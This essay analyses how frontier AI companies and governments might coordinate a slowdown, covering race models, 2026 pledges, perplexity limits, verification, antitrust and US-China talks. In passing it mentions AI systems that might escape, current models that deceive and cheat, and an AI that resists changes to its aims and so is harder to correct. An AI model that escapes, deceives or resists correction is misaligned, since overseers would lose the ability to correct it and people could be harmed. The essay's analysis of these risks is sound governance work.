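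Both firms would do better to stop together after two years. When both advance, the customers they take from each other cancel out, so their profits grow by only 20 percent a year, and the disaster rate reaches 20 percent at the end of the second year. The accumulated risk by then is also about 20 percent. But a firm that expected its rival to stop at that point would keep going, because advancing alone would still raise its profits by 40 percent a year. Competition therefore adds most of a year of racing and doubles the risk, even though neither firm is reckless or badly informed.

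The firms in this model care only about profits, so a society that also valued lives would want them to stop sooner. The model also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a finished AI system stayed dangerous, for example because it might escape, a firm would weigh its gain from continuing against how much continuing would add to the risk, rather than against the total risk. A severe but constant danger would then give the firm no reason to stop, because it would face that danger either way.

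### What slow news and distrust do

Real companies can't immediately tell whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* examines this with a race that has already passed the stopping point, where the disaster rate is 100 percent a year. A firm's own progress adds 50 percent a year to its profits, its rival's progress takes away 25 percent, and firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. If news of a stop takes three months on average to reach the rival, there is a 20 percent chance that disaster happens before the news arrives.

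When news is slow, stopping alone can be pointless, and both firms may then race forever. In this example, that happens only if the news takes more than 15 years on average, because racing forever is almost certain to end in disaster. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each delays because it would prefer the other to stop first.

Distrust does more damage. The table shows the value of four strategies, in multiples of current annual profit, if each firm thinks there is only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. "Wait and see" means continuing to race after an agreed date until there is proof that the rival has stopped.

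| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Stop on an agreed date | Wait and see | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| One year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Three months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs three years to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is so damaging that the firm does better to stop on the agreed date and hope the rival does too. With a delay of one year, waiting for proof is better for each firm than keeping the agreement, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the better transparency ends the agreement without giving either firm another reason to stop. With a delay of three months, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

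With these numbers, the agreed date fails once news takes less than about two and a quarter years to arrive, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only once it takes less than about seven months. Moderate improvements in monitoring can therefore make things worse, while large ones help. Trust still matters when news is fast. If news takes three months and each firm sees a one-in-twelve chance that the other is willing to stop, there is up to a 55 percent chance that two willing firms race forever. If each saw an even chance that the other was willing, that figure would be at most 0.5 percent.

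Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, and a one-in-twelve level of trust is enough to matter here only because racing is so deadly. But the agreement fails because a company that can easily check whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop before checking, and that doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Pacing, and models that rivals cannot see

Companies can also slow down without stopping. A later model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets two firms choose any speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster can strike only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. Firms can "race" at top speed or "pace" themselves to match safety research.

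Suppose safety research moves at 80 percent of top speed, progress affects profits as in the previous example, and being ahead of safety brings a constant disaster rate. If that rate is below 5 percent a year, firms that start level will not pace themselves permanently. Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 10 percent, pacing can last but unconditional racing can't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If safety research moved at only half of top speed, these cutoffs would rise to 12.5 and 25 percent, because pacing would mean giving up more progress.

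A danger that looks small may therefore be the hardest to manage. When the chance of a disaster is 4 percent a year, both firms race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent.

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company that cheats has time to build a lead before its rivals can see it. If firms discount the future by 30 percent a year and the disaster rate is 6 percent, pacing can last only if rivals see each other's progress within about two years. If the disaster rate is 5.5 percent, the limit is about one year. If the disaster rate is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay. If the whole race, including the discounting, ran ten times as fast, the two-year limit would shrink to about eleven weeks. This is why Fudenberg and Koh favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see models before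 release.

Under their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually holds back and lets it. Companies rarely mention holding back in this way. The leader's loss can be small. In one example, a leader that slows down until a determined racer draws level, then resumes racing, earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. But even a small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse, so an outside reward might persuade it to slow down.

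### What the companies have offered

The Davos remarks were not commitments. In June, Anthropic went a little further and wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The systems for verifying this do not exist, so the condition cannot yet be met. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but its offer specifies none of these.

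In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures make it harder for any company to say that its rivals would never consider slowing down, which is useful when mistrust is the obstacle. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. The signatories asked for the option to slow down, but the statement does not commit any company to using it.

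In August, OpenAI slowed down and kept its largest planned training run on hold, the only case here in which a company visibly gave something up. It slowed down because it suspected that a model had Critical cyber abilities, and it did not wait for rivals to do the same. Outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and OpenAI let assessors in two months later.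 Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Of these offers, the plan is the most concrete on verification, but it does not specify what rate of progress would be too fast.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November, OpenAI tried to supply such a limit. Pachocki wanted the industry to use a shared metric called perplexity, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on companies to agree on limits to AI's intelligence and to put safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

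Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. If the model gave the N pieces that really came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model might reach 3. An agreement could forbid companies from going below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

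The measure has advantages. It is a single number, it improves fairly smoothly as developers train larger models, and an evaluator with access to a model could calculate it on text the company had never seen. Companies would have to agree on the text and on how to compare models that divide text into pieces differently, but these problems are manageable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections in December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving prediction and use its chips for reinforcement learning instead, which can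 make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

This weakness matters particularly for recursive self-improvement, because perplexity could miss a model's skill at running experiments. A limit would probably need to combine perplexity with tests of research ability and a measure of how fast the company's models are improving. This combined limit would be harder to game but also harder to agree on.

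| Offer in 2026 | Trigger | Means of verification | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January | Every competitor pauses | None | An enforceable agreement |
| Anthropic's pledge, June | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Systems that do not yet exist | Rules for starting, ending and judging a pause |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | None | Tools that governments would help develop | A commitment to use them |
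| OpenAI's training pause, August | Suspected Critical cyber abilities | Mostly the company's own account | An outside decision on when to resume |
| Amodei's plan, September | None stated | Embedded evaluators | An agreed limit on the pace |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | A model reaches an agreed level | Perplexity | A judge of whether safeguards are adequate |
| Kaplan's reply, December | None | Anthropic's published figures | A measure that covers research ability |

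### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A company that joins a pause needs to know that its rivals have stopped their known projects and have no secret ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a similar pair of problems for states. Inspectors can examine a known system if its owner lets them in, but the owner may fear that they will leak its methods. Ruling out unknown systems could require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a whole country.

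Anthropic considers verifying a joint slowdown much harder than verifying earlier arms control agreements. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and the chips have many innocent uses. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work, but notes that such regimes took decades to build.

A slowdown in automated research is harder to verify than a halt to one giant training run. A company can use the same chips to serve customers or run research agents, so counting chips would not show what it was doing with them. Inspectors would need records of the work itself and a way to confirm that the records were complete. Evaluators embedded in the company could look for both, and Amodei points out that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees in the same way.

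The frequency of inspections matters as much as how much evaluators can see. If evaluators inspect a company once a month and have a 50 percent chance of spotting a violation each time, they will take about two months on average to catch a continuing one. At today's pace of AI research, that might be good enough. If research ran ten times as fast, the company would make about 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace before evaluators caught it.

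### Showing that a lead would not be abused

A rival state may also refuse to slow down, or may attack, because it fears what the leader would do with its lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could.

A state's promise is credible only if breaking it would do the state more harm than good. Usually the threat of a damaged reputation makes such promises credible, but a state with a decisive lead might no longer care what others thought of it. Spending money today doesn't prove sincerity, because an aggressive state would spend as much to avoid being attacked while it built up its lead. Intentions can also change. Other states might trust the current American government but doubt the next one, or doubt that anyone would stay restrained with so much power.

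Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that a state would suffer only if it broke its word. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips would be better collateral than money, which might seem trivial to a country made rich by AI. But a country with a decisive lead might be able to retake the chips by force, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept this arrangement today.

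Building AI that refuses to help attack other states would be a stronger guarantee, but no one knows how to do it reliably. With recursive self-improvement, the AI must also refuse to build a successor that lacks the guarantee. A system that resists changes to its aims in this way would be harder to correct if its developers had made a mistake, so reassuring foreign governments like this could increase the risk of losing control.

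Less ambitious steps include giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to strike first. Patell and Guest argue that these could be enough, because other states are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible and may need only modest reassurance. But they warn that some of these steps could speed up the race if other states take them as a hint that the United States already has something to hide.

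### Antitrust law

Even companies that trusted one another might not be allowed to agree on a pause. American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, since competitors would promise not to develop or release products. A court might instead weigh the pause's benefits against its harms, but safety could still fail as a defence, as it did when the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

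The proposal *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways to arrange a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk in this, but also little effect.
- Developers agree in advance to pause. This would be more effective and has the greatest legal risk.
- Developers each sign a contract with the same auditor, who tests their models and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.
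- The law requires developers to pause. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that competitors made an agreement. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer vague offers, which rivals have the least reason to believe.

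Felstead's warning soon proved relevant. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that AI chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just similar opinions. Altman's clearest promise was to match Anthropic on access for evaluators, which does not in itself limit what either company develops. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking to each other, because a company that loses an antitrust case may owe three times the damage it caused.

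Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Constantin points out that Europe has no obvious authority to grant a similar waiver, so a US waiver might not be enough for companies that operate worldwide. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which exchanges of safety information are acceptable, but their guidance would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A law would protect companies much better if they agreed to limit research itself.

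### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement among American companies would do little to reassure them about Chinese ones, so talks between the two governments matter. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel could help keep a false alarm from becoming a conflict, but it does not require either side to slow down.

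Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

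The announced terms contain no limit on training or automated research, no inspections and no definition of human control. The talks may still be worth having, because they give each side evidence about whether the other is willing to stop, and judging by the models, such trust can matter more than fast monitoring. But spoken promises are weak evidence, since a government that didn't intend to slow down could make them just as easily.

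### The case against slowing down

The strongest practical worry is that careful developers would slow down while careless ones caught up. Anthropic accepts that this could leave everyone less safe. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by an estimated four months. If the developers of downloadable models kept up their present pace, they would overtake the leading closed developers during a five-month pause by the latter.

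But followers might not keep up that pace, because they learn from the leaders' published results and products, and some have less computing power. A pause at the frontier could therefore slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. A leader could reduce the risk of being overtaken by pausing for less time than its lead, or by continuing to develop AI slowly. That risk is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a verified slowdown that includes every developer near the frontier. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) observed in September that the major companies rarely agree on something so important, but that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

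Slowing AI development could also delay cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, still favours slowing down because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. The extra time would help only if companies used it for this research. If they stockpiled chips and ideas instead, the race could be faster after the pause than before it.

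Critics also doubt that companies would keep their word, since one that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Embedded evaluators would make secret work riskier, and so would employees, many of whom have publicly said they want the option to slow down. A large secret project needs many skilled people to keep quiet. It would need fewer once AI did most of the research, so employees would become a weaker safeguard as recursive self-improvement came closer.

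Others suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He argues that the industry should not police itself. A limit that froze every company in its current place would suit the leader. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the pace. But Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence and signed the July statement, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

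A leader could also let its rivals catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, to show that it was not protecting its position. None of the companies' offers includes this. It would be strong evidence of sincerity, but unless the rivals had first accepted the same safeguards, it would also bring about the outcome that opponents of a slowdown fear most.
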